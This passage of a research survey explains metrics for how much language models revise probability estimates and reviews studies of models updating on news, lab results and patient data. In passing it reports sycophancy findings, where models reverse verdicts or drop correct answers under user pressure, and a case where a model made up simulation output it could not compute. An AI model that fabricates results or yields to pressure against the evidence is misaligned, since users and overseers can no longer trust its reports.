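When the consideration is itself a number, such as another forecaster's estimate, the reference can be the distance to that number. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives the standard measure, the weight of advice:

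weight of advice = (later estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 40, the advice is 60 and the later estimate is 50, the weight is 0.5. Under a simple model of averaging, this means the reasoner trusts the advice as much as its own estimate, while a weight of 0.75 means it trusts the advice three times as much. The measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. The share of the remaining distance to 0 or 100 percent that an estimate moves is a special case, with that endpoint as the advice.

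### Comparing a model with itself under a plain prompt

A researcher may want to know whether a reasoning framework (a fixed procedure, such as listing arguments for and against before answering) makes a model's estimates change less. The comparison is then with the same model, on the same considerations, without the framework. One option is:

framework ratio = update size with the framework ÷ update size with a plain prompt

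This formula has no standard name, but similar ratios are in use. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked models for moral verdicts and had a simulated user push back. The models could sometimes reply freely and sometimes had to use a fixed format. Huang and Zhang define "relative attenuation" as 1 minus the ratio of the fixed-format effect to the free-reply effect. They compute it from averages over models, which keeps a single tiny effect in the denominator from dominating the result.

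*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) measured how steeply a model's recommended share of stocks rises with the client's stated risk tolerance, and compared the slopes under two versions of the prompt. One slope was 96 to 100 percent of the other in five models and 77 percent in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The study's benchmark was 33 percent, because people's answers to questions about risk are so unreliable that an answer one level higher should raise the estimate of their true attitude by only a third of a level. A ratio near 1 can therefore be a fault, and a framework ratio below 1 could be either an improvement or a loss of sensitivity.

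A framework can also change the first estimate, which makes the ratio of percentage-point changes misleading. Suppose a model moves from 40 to 50 percent with the plain prompt and from 10 to 14 percent with the framework. In percentage points, the change with the framework is 0.4 times the change with the plain prompt, so the framework seems to have cut the update by more than half. In log odds, the changes are 1.8 dB with the plain prompt and 1.7 dB with the framework, a ratio of 0.94, so the consideration had nearly the same weight both times.

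### Estimates that are not a single probability

For amounts that must be positive, such as prices or waiting times, a change can be measured by the logarithm of the ratio of the new estimate to the old, much as a change in a probability can be measured in log odds. With base-2 logarithms, a doubling counts as +1 and a halving as −1, so a forecast that goes from 10 years to 20 and back changes by +1 and then −1. The percentage changes would be +100% and −50%. The unit cancels, so the result is the same whether a price is in dollars or euros.

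Researchers need to convert dates to waiting times before computing a ratio. If a model in 2026 moves a forecast from 2036 to 2046, the waiting time doubles from 10 to 20 years, but the ratio of the two calendar years is only 1.005. Logarithms are undefined for zero and negative values, so for quantities that can take those values, such as a company's profit, researchers can report the plain difference or divide it by the spread of experts' estimates.

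Some studies measure agreement on a Likert scale, which has numbered steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) defines the belief update as the difference between two such ratings. This difference is an absolute size in steps, but the step from 3 to 4 may not represent as much change as the step from 6 to 7.

When a question has several possible answers, the model can give a probability for each, and the change is then between two whole distributions. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It uses entropy, the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the options, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread:

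divergence = entropy of the average distribution − average of the two entropies

The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence. Both run from 0, when nothing has changed, to 1, when the two distributions have no option in common.

Suppose a model gives three candidates 50, 30 and 20 percent, reads a news report, and then gives them 50, 20 and 30. A measure that tracked only the leading candidate would show no change. The average of the two distributions is 50, 25 and 25, which has an entropy of 1.500, while each distribution has an entropy of 1.485. The divergence is therefore about 0.015, and the distance is 0.12.

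Papers differ on which of the two they use. Roy (2025), *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, uses the divergence to measure how far persuasive arguments shifted models playing skeptical characters, while *Miscalibrated Belief Updates* uses the distance to compare a model's beliefs with correct ones. The same change looks much smaller as a divergence than as a distance. Neither measure distinguishes a change toward the evidence from a change away from it.

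The distance also works for a yes-or-no question. Among the three changes in the table, it is largest for the change from 90 to 96 percent (0.101) and smallest for the change from 2 to 5 percent (0.070), with the remaining change at 0.085. Unlike log odds, it stays finite when an estimate is exactly 0 or 100 percent.

### Flip rates

Many studies record only whether the model's final answer changed. The flip rate is the share of trials in which it changed. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) defines a belief shift as a reversed answer to a yes-or-no question because reversals are easy to count reliably across thousands of trials. It acknowledges that graded scores could capture finer shifts.

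If a model answers "yes" whenever its estimate is above 50 percent, a fall from 51 to 49 percent counts as a flip, but a fall from 99 to 51 percent does not. Kumaran and colleagues found that advice agreeing with the model's answer led to almost no flips, yet raised the model's confidence by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), when models abandoned a correct answer under pressure, the wrong option the prompt promoted started with an average probability of 0.06 and gained 0.79. A flip rate counts that the same as a gain of 0.02 that crosses the midpoint.

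The flip rate also depends heavily on which questions the researcher picks. Huang and Zhang sampled each model's moral verdict 21 times to see how settled it was, then had the user state the opposite opinion. They measured the effect of that opinion as the flip rate minus the rate in identical conversations without it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 percentage points on the ten questions where its verdicts were most divided, 18 points where all 21 had agreed, and 26 points overall. With a different mix of questions, the overall effect for the same model could have been between 18 and 92 points.

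Reversal rates also depend on the answer format. *Jagged Judges* (2026) found that after one turn of pressure, models acting as judges reversed yes-or-no verdicts three to four times as often as ratings on a Likert scale. Huang and Zhang point out that a single flip rate does not distinguish a model that corrects a mistake from one that gives in.

Flip rates are useful when the answer determines an action, such as whether to approve a loan, but they can't replace a measure of the update's size.

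### Averaging over many questions

If a model raises its estimate by 10 points on half the questions and lowers it by 10 on the other half, its average signed update is zero and its average absolute update is 10. Zeng and Zhang report that letting Qwen3-8B see its own previous assessment of a patient had an average signed effect of +9.5 points and an average absolute effect of 14.9. Combining the two averages shows that rises contributed 12.2 points to the absolute average and falls contributed 2.7.

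The average absolute change also includes the noise floor, which is the change that random variation produces on its own. Jhang's signed movement avoids both this noise and the cancelling of opposite changes, but only where each consideration has an expected direction.

An average also doesn't show how many updates were zero. A mean of 10 points could come from a model that always moves 10, or from one that moves 20 half the time and doesn't move the other half. In five of the configurations that Jhang tested, 7 to 15 percent of the added sentences left the stated probability unchanged. When Yuan and colleagues check the direction of a change, they count any change below a threshold as zero. That is reasonable protection against noise, but a threshold in points can discard large relative changes in the probability of rare events. A threshold of 5 points would discard a move from 2 to 5 percent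 (4.1 dB) but keep a move from 50 to 56 percent (1.0 dB).

Log odds have the opposite weakness, because changes in estimates near 0 or 100 percent dominate the average. Suppose a model moves from 50 to 55 percent on nine questions and from 1 to 0.1 percent on a tenth. The tenth question accounts for 2 percent of the total movement in points but 56 percent in decibans. Rounding makes this worse, because answering 2 percent instead of 1 shifts the estimate by 3 decibans, while answering 51 instead of 50 shifts it by 0.2.

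An answer of exactly 0 or 100 percent has infinite log odds, so the researcher has to replace it with a less extreme value, and the size of the measured update depends on that value. A fall from 5 percent to 0 counts as 7 dB if the lowest allowed value is 1 percent and as 17 dB if it is 0.1 percent. The median update is much less sensitive to these cases than the mean, and grouping the questions by first estimate shows whether a few extreme ones account for the result.

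Relative sizes can be combined across questions by averaging the ratios or by taking the ratio of the averages. Suppose the reference updates on two questions are 10 points and 0.5 points, and the model's updates are 10 and 3. The ratios are 1 and 6, which average 3.5, but the ratio of the averages is about 1.24. The ratio of the averages is usually more trustworthy because it gives little weight to questions where the correct change was close to zero.

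### What to report

The most useful thing a study can publish is the pair of estimates for every question, because readers can then compute any of these measures for themselves. Alongside the pairs, it should report:

- the average absolute update in points and in decibans, each next to the noise floor on the same scale, with the rule for handling answers of 0 and 100 percent;
- the average signed update wherever the considerations have an expected direction, and the share of questions on which the estimate didn't move;
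- the size relative to a reference update, if a defensible one exists, with the formula written out;
- the flip rate, if the answers lead to decisions, broken down by how close the first estimates were to the point where the answer changes.

Decibans are the best main measure for a study of how models weigh considerations, if few of the estimates are near 0 or 100 percent. If many are, percentage points are safer, and the study should compare only questions with similar first estimates.

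## How large a change should be: tests of probabilistic consistency

For most real questions, nobody knows how far a consideration should move an estimate. Researchers can still check, without an answer key, whether a model's numbers are consistent with each other. In the festival example, a first estimate of 80 percent and a likelihood ratio of one quarter implied a later estimate of 50 percent. A model that gives the first two numbers should also give the third, whether or not they are accurate. Other tests use only the sequence of estimates, because a rational reasoner's updates must follow certain patterns on average.

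### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran and colleagues built their test from short texts. In one, a speaker discusses literature, says "I prefer reading social observers" and then names a favorite author. They measured the probability a model gave to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words, with and without the remark. They also measured the probability of the words "social observers" when the speaker had already named Austen, and when the speaker had already named Shakespeare. Each probability came from a separate run.

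Bayes' rule connects these numbers:

implied update = log(probability of the remark given Austen ÷ probability of the remark given Shakespeare)

observed update = log odds of Austen against Shakespeare with the remark − the same log odds without it

If the remark is three times as probable after Austen as after Shakespeare, the implied update is +4.8 dB. If the odds of Austen against Shakespeare rise from 1:2 to 1:1, the observed update is +3.0 dB. Comparing two authors at a time means the researcher doesn't have to list every author the speaker might have named.

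The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the implied and observed updates over a whole dataset. Imran and colleagues had GPT-4o write material in ten categories, which gave 6,460 comparisons per model. They report these results for a small and a large model from each of five families:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Updates in the implied direction |
|---|---|---|---|
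| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 74% and 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 15 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 74% and 76% |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Larger models therefore came closer to what Bayes' rule requires, although even the best model in the table updated in the wrong direction on about a quarter of the comparisons.

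Correlation ignores scale, so if three remarks imply updates of +2, +4 and −6 dB, a model that updates by +1, +2 and −3 dB gets a coefficient of 1. A model that updates by +5, +6 and +1 dB also gets a coefficient of 1, although the last remark should have lowered its log odds by 6 dB.

Imran and colleagues considered averaging the squared difference between the two updates instead, which would penalize both of these models. They rejected that measure because it would give a perfect score to a model that assigns every word the same probability. Such a model makes no updates, which is what its likelihoods imply. They suspect that an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 found no gain in consistency because it used an error measure of this kind.

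A simpler remedy is to report the slope alongside the correlation. The low slopes in this study may not mean that the models were too cautious. The probability of a phrase depends on its wording as well as its meaning, so the implied updates may overstate how much evidence the remarks contained. Consistent with this, the slope was lowest for the remarks to which the models assigned the lowest probability. The study also covered only models without chat training.

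Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, reported both figures for larger models playing a repeated game against an opponent of unknown type. Each type chose its moves with fixed probabilities, so the correct likelihoods came from the game, not the model. If one type plays move A 80 percent of the time and the other plays it 40 percent of the time, every A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the model's estimate from its internal activations.

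For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope was about 1 in the early rounds and later fell below 1, which means the updates became too small. The coefficient for these internal estimates also dropped to less than half its starting value by round ten, but that drop alone would have shown only that the updates followed the evidence less closely.

### Computing the later estimate from the model's own numbers

A more direct test computes the later estimate that the model's other answers imply and subtracts it from the one the model gives. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, by Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), applied this test to medical records from a diabetes dataset. They split each patient's measurements at random into two groups. The model read the first group, for instance one pregnancy and a glucose level of 106, and answered T or F when asked whether the profile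 was diabetic. The probability of the token "T" was the first estimate, p. The model then read the remaining measurements and answered again.

The researchers also asked how probable the remaining measurements were if the patient had diabetes (call this a) and if the patient did not (b). The implied later estimate is then:

p* = a × p ÷ (a × p + b × (1 − p))

Suppose a model first estimates a 30 percent chance of diabetes, then rates the new measurements three times as probable with diabetes as without it. The implied estimate is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or 56 percent. If the model answers 75 percent, the gap is 19 points.

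Pal and colleagues tested seven models and averaged the squares of these gaps. The average was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the worst. The square roots of the lowest and highest averages are 24 and 50 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports a lower average difference of up to 30 percent. The figures are compatible because squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so an average squared gap of 0.25 is possible with any average gap from 25 to 50 points.

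The researchers then compared the estimates with the actual diagnoses. For every model except GPT-4o, the later estimate was less accurate than both the implied estimate and the first estimate, which was based on only half of the patient's record. Losing accuracy after seeing the rest of the record is a more serious failing than inconsistency, and measuring it does not require the likelihoods that the models supplied.

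A gap between the stated and implied estimates doesn't show which of the four numbers is wrong, and it is strange to ask for the probability of one particular combination of age, weight and blood readings. The probabilities also came from raw token scores, which are often too extreme, as Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma 3 12B. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the estimates were read.

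Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, a study from Apple, measured the difference in units of information. Their "information processing gap" builds on work by the economist Arnold Zellner. As *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) explains, Zellner compared the information going into an update (the first estimate and the likelihoods) with the information coming out, and showed that only Bayes' rule loses none. For a yes-or-no question with a stated later estimate q and an implied one p*, the loss is:

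gap = q × log₂(q ÷ p*) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p*))

In the diabetes example, the stated estimate is 75 percent and the implied estimate is 56 percent, a gap of 0.11 bits. The gap is zero only when the two estimates are equal.

Chen and colleagues tried several procedures for getting a model to take evidence into account. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others produced updates that looked more like a learned rule of thumb. A result of this kind therefore applies to a model used with a particular procedure, and might differ with another.

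Models revise their probabilities much more consistently when they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models play Twenty Questions about a hidden animal. After each answer, the model gave probabilities for the remaining animals, and the researchers compared these with the probabilities implied by the model's own likelihoods. Without reasoning, all five models' probabilities differed widely from the implied ones after a few questions. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

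Filbry and colleagues also invented a world of fictional proteins in which the prompt supplied every probability, so the correct answer could be calculated. Models with reasoning got it almost exactly right. A harder version required a numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, so it made up the output. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

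The results of a consistency test can also depend on whether the model answers all the questions in one conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for contradictions. If a model gives 60 percent to one outcome and 50 percent to the only alternative, someone could sell it a $1 bet on each for $1.10 in total. Only one bet would pay out, so the model would lose 10 cents whatever happened. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. When each question had its own conversation, most of the 30 scenarios contained a contradiction for nearly every model and type of probability rule. When the questions shared a conversation, the share of scenarios with a contradiction fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

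But a single conversation can make a model look more consistent than it is. Once the model has written down its first estimate and its likelihoods, it can calculate the answer the researcher is looking for, and the test becomes a test of arithmetic. The best setup is the one that matches how people will use the model.

### The Martingale Score

Likelihoods are hard to elicit, but consistency can be tested without them. A rational reasoner cannot expect its estimate to rise, because a reasoner who expects that should already have raised the estimate. Someone at 60 percent may think tomorrow's news is equally likely to move the estimate to 80 or to 40, but the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, has to be 60. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

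He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test. They fit a straight line through many pairs of estimates:

update = slope × first estimate + constant

The slope, called the Martingale Score, equals the covariance of the update and the first estimate, divided by the variance of the first estimate. If the average update is zero at every value of the first estimate, the covariance is zero, and so is the slope. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to rise and low ones to fall. He, Shirado and colleagues call this entrenchment, since the model moves further toward the side it already favored. With a slope of 0.10, the average update is 2 percentage points higher for estimates that start at 80 percent than for those that start at 60 percent.

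The tests covered forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. Six models reasoned step by step under three system prompts, for a total of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. The slope was positive in 51 of them. It averaged 0.04 per reasoning step for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. On the forecasting questions, higher scores went with less accurate final estimates. Setups with a score near zero were slightly more accurate than answering 50 percent every time, and those near 0.04 were less accurate.

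The estimates in this study came from another model, usually GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and gave a probability before the first step and after each one. It was told to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer." The score therefore measures how far the reasoning would move a reader, which may differ from how far the tested model's own estimate moved. Other judge models and two human evaluators gave probabilities that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88. These correlations show that readers react similarly to the same text, but not that their estimates match those of the model that wrote it.

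A positive slope can also come from a reasoner that updates correctly but whose first estimates were too cautious. Suppose a model gives 60 percent to a group of events of which 80 percent happen, and 40 percent to another group of which 20 percent happen. After reading conclusive reports, it moves every estimate to 100 or 0. The average estimate rises by 20 points in the first group and falls by 20 in the second, so the slope is strongly positive even though every update was correct. The martingale property concerns the reasoner's own expectations, so the slope has to be zero in real data only if the first estimates match how often such events happen. In the forecasting data, the slope's link with lower accuracy is some evidence against this explanation.

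A slope of zero does not prove that a model is rational. A model that raises every estimate by 10 points has a slope of zero, because the constant in the equation accounts for the whole change. Researchers should therefore report the constant too.

#### How noise lowers the slope

Random variation in the first estimate pushes the slope below zero even when the model is perfectly rational. If chance makes the first reading 5 points too high, the update, which is the later estimate minus the first, comes out 5 points too low. High readings then tend to precede falls. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, give the size of the effect. Let V be the variance of the true first estimates across questions and σ² the variance of the noise in each reading. The noise contributes −σ² to the covariance and adds σ² to the variance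 of the first estimates, so a rational reasoner's slope becomes:

slope from noise alone = −σ² ÷ (V + σ²)

With a true spread of 20 points and noise of 5 points, this is −25 ÷ (400 + 25), or about −0.06. That is as large as many of the scores in the original study, which did not correct for noise. A rational model would appear to overreact, and one with a true slope of +0.06 would appear rational.

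Independent noise of this kind cannot explain the positive scores that He, Shirado and colleagues found. If anything, the true slopes were larger than the measured ones. With the noise and spread in the example, a measured slope of 0.037 would correspond to a true slope of about 0.10. The actual correction is unknown because the judge gave all its probabilities for a text in one reply, so its errors were probably not independent.

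The remedy is to use two separate readings of the first estimate, A and B, so that the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other:

corrected slope = covariance of (later estimate − A) with B ÷ covariance of A with B

Akke and colleagues had a long series of estimates, so they could use the estimate from the preceding step as the second reading. They checked the method on a simulated rational agent with noisy readings, where the ordinary slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was +0.002, indistinguishable from zero. In a before-and-after trial, the researcher can get the second reading by asking the first question again in a new session.

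*From Drift to Coherence* applies the martingale property to the token probabilities of a model that repeatedly reads its own earlier answers.

### Excess movement

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021) develop another test for estimates that change several times. A rational person who learns something must on average become more certain, so someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting to the news. A person may also not be updating rationally if they become very certain after hardly changing their estimate.

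They measure movement by the squared change in the estimate and uncertainty by p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50 percent and zero at 0 and 100. For a rational reasoner, the two quantities have to match on average:

expected sum of squared changes = expected fall in p × (1 − p)

The proof takes two lines. Let p be the current estimate and q the next one, which must average p.

expected (q − p)² = expected q² − p²

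expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − expected q(1 − q) = expected q² − p²

Excess movement is the sum of squared changes minus the fall in uncertainty. A positive average suggests overreaction, and a negative one suggests entrenchment or too little response. The test works for any kind of evidence, and the researcher does not need to know how strong each piece was.

Suppose an estimate goes from 50 percent to 80, back to 50, up to 80 and back to 50. The squared changes add up to 4 × 0.09, or 0.36, and uncertainty ends where it began, at 0.25, so excess movement is 0.36. If the estimate instead rises from 50 to 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, the squared changes add up to only 0.04, but uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so excess movement is −0.12. Either path could happen to a rational reasoner by chance, so only the average over many questions is informative.

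For a single update, some algebra reduces the measure to a simple product:

excess movement = (1 − 2p) × (q − p)

Excess movement is positive for any change toward 50 percent and negative for any change away from it. It is zero for any change that starts at exactly 50 percent, so a model that goes from 50 to 99 percent because of a rumor shows no excess movement.

The product also shows that this test is closely related to the Martingale Score. If the average update is zero, average excess movement equals −2 × slope × the variance of the first estimates. Reporting both measures therefore adds little when a study has only two estimates per question. Excess movement is more useful for long series, where it gives a separate figure for every question.

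Noise inflates this measure as well. Each change is the difference between two readings, so their errors add 2σ² to the expected squared change, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ is 5 percentage points (0.05), noise adds 0.005 per update and 0.05 over ten updates, which is a fifth of the initial uncertainty for a question that starts at 50 percent. Noise also tends to make consecutive changes point in opposite directions, because a reading that is too high by chance produces a rise and then a fall. Akke and colleagues, who used the measure on models choosing laboratory experiments, estimate the noise from this pattern. In their simulation of a rational agent, correcting for noise reduced apparent excess movement from 0.024 per step to about zero.

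### Beliefs without probabilities

A model may also have to revise a set of plain statements that it accepts or rejects. Philosophers and computer scientists have a standard theory for this, AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. It requires a reasoner to accept the new information, avoid contradicting itself, and change no more than it has to. If someone who believes that it rained and that the bakery is closed learns that it did not rain, they should still believe that the bakery is closed unless that belief depended on the rain.

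*AGM-Bench* tests seven models on 2,400 artificial scenarios of this sort. All the models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they systematically broke the requirement of minimal change by giving up unrelated beliefs. Over a series of revisions, they also kept information that a later statement had withdrawn. Models trained for reasoning, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on a single revision, but their performance fell faster over a series. These models are now old, but the finding still matters for measuring updates because a model can revise the estimate under study correctly while wrongly changing others that nobody asked about.

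### Consistent and wrong

A model can pass these tests with badly mistaken estimates. For example, a model whose likelihoods treat every argument and fact as irrelevant should never update, and if it never does, the gap between its stated and implied estimates is zero. Its Martingale Score and excess movement are also zero, so it scores perfectly on all three measures. Its Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is undefined, because a correlation can't be calculated when nothing varies.

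A model at the opposite extreme, which treats a worthless horoscope as conclusive, can also pass. For example, it could move from 60 percent to 100 if the horoscope is favorable, which happens 60 percent of the time, and to 0 otherwise. Its average later estimate would be 60 percent, so the martingale property would hold. The expected squared change would be 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24, which is exactly the uncertainty that the change removes. If the model also gave likelihoods that treated the horoscope as conclusive, it would pass the direct comparison too.

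A model's likelihoods can be so wrong that updating consistently with them makes its results worse. Chen and colleagues found that updates that departed from Bayes' rule often led to better results on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation with the model's own numbers. They conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is faulty. For example, if a model overrates the strength of each piece of evidence, it will revise too much by following its own likelihoods exactly, and a rule of thumb that revises less will do better. In the diabetes records, however, the implied estimates were usually more accurate than the stated ones, so neither the stated nor the implied update is a safe reference in general.

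Checking outcomes would immediately reveal the horoscope believer's overconfidence, since only 60 percent of the claims it rated as certain would turn out to be true.

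## How far models move on real evidence

The main studies differ on whether language models revise their estimates too little or too much, partly because they used different standards for how large a change should be. Models appeared to revise too little after reading news about world events and too much after reading the results of laboratory experiments. The studies also tested different models.

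| Study | Evidence | Models | Reference | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | News headlines | Six small models | Human forecasters | Too little movement |
| Igoe and colleagues | Biology experiments | Qwen3, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and trained versions of Qwen3 | Actual outcomes | Too much |
| Zeng and Zhang | Patients' breathing measurements | Qwen3-8B | Equal changes in the opposite direction | More movement for bad news |
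| Akke and colleagues | Results of experiments the model chose | Five, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The model's own gain in certainty | Too much |
| *Miscalibrated Belief Updates* | Bets in poker | Llama 3.1 70B | Calculated probabilities | Too much, and nearly unrelated to the evidence |
| Samanta and colleagues | Coin flips | Seven, with 3 to 70 billion parameters | Bayes' rule | Too little in small models, too much in large ones |

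### News, with human forecasters as the reference

Yuan and colleagues took questions about future events from Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts and revise them as events unfold. They matched the questions with news items to make 1,613 pairs. For each pair, a model estimated the probability of the event, read a short excerpt of the news and estimated the probability again. The news was more recent than the model's training data, so the model could not already have known it. The study used the change in the human forecast as the reference for how much the model should move. The models had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and half of them had extra training in reasoning.

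Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models often moved in the right direction but by far too little. Their numbers support both claims only weakly.

The researchers classified every change as up, down or unchanged. Depending on the model, the changes in stated probabilities matched the human forecasters' on 22 to 35 percent of the pairs, while picking a label at random would match on 33 percent. The models did better when the researchers asked only which way the news should move the forecast, and the best model agreed with the forecasters on 49 percent of the pairs. The excerpts therefore contained usable information, and the models lost some of it when they had to give two separate probabilities.

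A more basic problem with the claim about size is that the paper's measures don't show whether a model moved more or less than the forecasters. The revised paper of February 2026 still uses the average squared difference between the model's change and the forecasters' change. For stated probabilities this was 0.023 to 0.027, which corresponds to a typical gap of 15 to 16 percentage points. If the forecasters go up by 20 points, a model that goes up by 5 and a model that goes up by 35 both score 0.0225. The paper's other measure of size, a squared error in percentage changes, has the same problem.

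The paper's main results do not show that models move too little, because they do not compare the average sizes of the models' and humans' changes. Some of its other results suggest that models move too much. The models often changed their estimates when the forecasters had not, and the two larger reasoning models did so more often when they read a question's whole news history instead of the latest item. But the same two models tended to answer "still" when asked only for a direction.

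The human forecast is also a debatable reference. It combines many people's estimates, and some of those people may not have returned to the site since the news broke. Its change between two dates also reflects everything the forecasters learned in that time, while the model may have read a single headline, so a smaller change by the model could be correct. Among individual forecasters, frequent small revisions are a sign of skill.

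FutureSim, another benchmark, gives models real news articles in order of publication and has them keep updating their forecasts on 330 questions. According to Mentat's *The forecast that won't update*, a brief summary of that work, the models mostly stayed with their first guess.

### Sixteen laboratory findings

Igoe and colleagues avoided the problem of human references by using hypotheses whose truth they could check. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The researchers withheld the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis and showed the model results from other experiments, such as the same drug in different cells or a different drug in the same cells. They also mixed in unrelated results. The model gave a probability that the hypothesis was true before reading any results and again after each one, up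 to 16.

They did this for 256 hypotheses in each of three fields: the effects of drugs on gene activity, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and the links between genetic variants and traits. Half of the hypotheses were true. They then measured each model's total change in log odds toward the correct answer, in decibans.

| Model | Movement toward the truth after 16 findings | Average squared error of its probabilities | Chance of rating a true hypothesis above a false one |
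|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 without thinking | 4.4 dB | 0.334 | 66% |
| Qwen3 trained as a classifier | 3.7 dB | 0.177 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.4 dB | 0.277 | 75% |

Qwen3's movement of 4.4 dB multiplies the odds on the truth by 2.7, which would take an estimate from 50 to 73 percent. Claude Opus 5's movement of 1.4 dB would take it only to 58 percent. The difference is too large to be chance, since the 95 percent intervals do not overlap (3.1 to 5.7 dB for Qwen3 and 1.0 to 1.8 dB for Claude Opus 5).

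Qwen3's probabilities had the largest errors of any model in the study, so the distance they moved doesn't show that it makes better use of evidence. Always answering 50 percent would have given an average squared error of 0.25, lower than the error of either Qwen3 or Claude Opus 5. The classifier, which the researchers had trained on this task to output a single number instead of text, moved almost as far as Qwen3 and had about half its error.

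#### How the first estimate complicates the ranking

A model should revise its estimate less when that estimate already reflects much of the information in the findings. On links between genetic variants and traits, the classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 73 percent before it was given any findings, and all sixteen findings together raised that by only 5 points. On the genes that cancer cells need, it started near 50 percent and gained 18 points. Log odds adjust for where the first estimate falls on the probability scale, but not for the information behind it. Some of the gap between Qwen3 and Claude Opus 5 could therefore reflect differences in the information each started with.

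Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3 with thinking also gave probabilities that were too low on average. Telling the models to start from 50 percent made their probabilities somewhat more accurate on average, but made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

#### Small total movement, large single updates

Claude Opus 5 had the smallest net movement, but its individual updates, like those of every other model in the study, were larger than the outcomes justified. Both can be true because updates in opposite directions cancel. For example, a model that moves by +5, −4, +4 and −4 dB moves 17 dB in all but ends up only 1 dB from where it started.

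Random variation exaggerates the overreaction. The researchers took only one answer from each text-generating model at each step, so chance differences between answers look like updates that the outcomes don't support. The classifier always gives the same number for the same input, and its updates were still more than twice as large as they should have been, so random variation cannot be the whole explanation.

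The models usually recognized whether a finding should raise or lower their estimates, and most changed their estimates little after inconclusive findings. They were much worse at judging how relevant a finding was. Biologists had ranked the types of evidence by relevance, and in the drug experiments the correlation between this ranking and the size of Qwen3's updates was only 0.07. The ranking is open to question, since all the models gave more weight than the biologists did to certain indirect genetic evidence.

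Qwen3 without thinking also failed a consistency test. The combined effect of one supporting and one contrary finding should equal the sum of their separate effects, but it differed from that sum by 7.5 dB. This is more than the model's estimate moved toward the truth in total after sixteen findings.

Training on outcomes did not guarantee updates of the right size, since the classifier's were still too large. The trained version of Qwen3 that states a probability without thinking first made updates close to the right size, and it left its probability unchanged after 68 percent of the findings. A good forecaster would often have had little reason to change its estimate, because 88 percent of the findings in the drug experiments were inconclusive.

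### Patients who get worse and patients who get better

Zeng and Zhang directly controlled the strength of the evidence when they tested Qwen3-8B's ventilator forecasts. At 4,545 points in the records of real intensive-care patients, they rewrote the newest breathing measurements to be slightly, moderately or strongly worse, or better by matching amounts.

| Change in the measurements | Average rise if worse (points) | Average fall if better (points) |
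|---|---|---|
| Slight | 16.4 | 11.7 |
| Moderate | 30.9 | 18.7 |
| Strong | 45.2 | 25.6 |

The pattern in the averages also held in nearly all individual cases. The revision grew with the strength of the evidence in 99.93 percent of the cases where the measurements got worse and in 97.58 percent of those where they improved. The estimate did not change when the researchers added neutral information, and it stayed the same 97 percent of the time when they repeated information the model already had.

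At every strength, however, worse measurements moved the estimate further than better ones. This remained true for moderate and strong changes after Zeng and Zhang divided each revision by the room the estimate had to move. With strong changes, the proportional revision was larger for the worse measurements in 67 percent of cases and for the better ones in 27 percent. Such a model might be slow to lower its estimate for a patient who was recovering.

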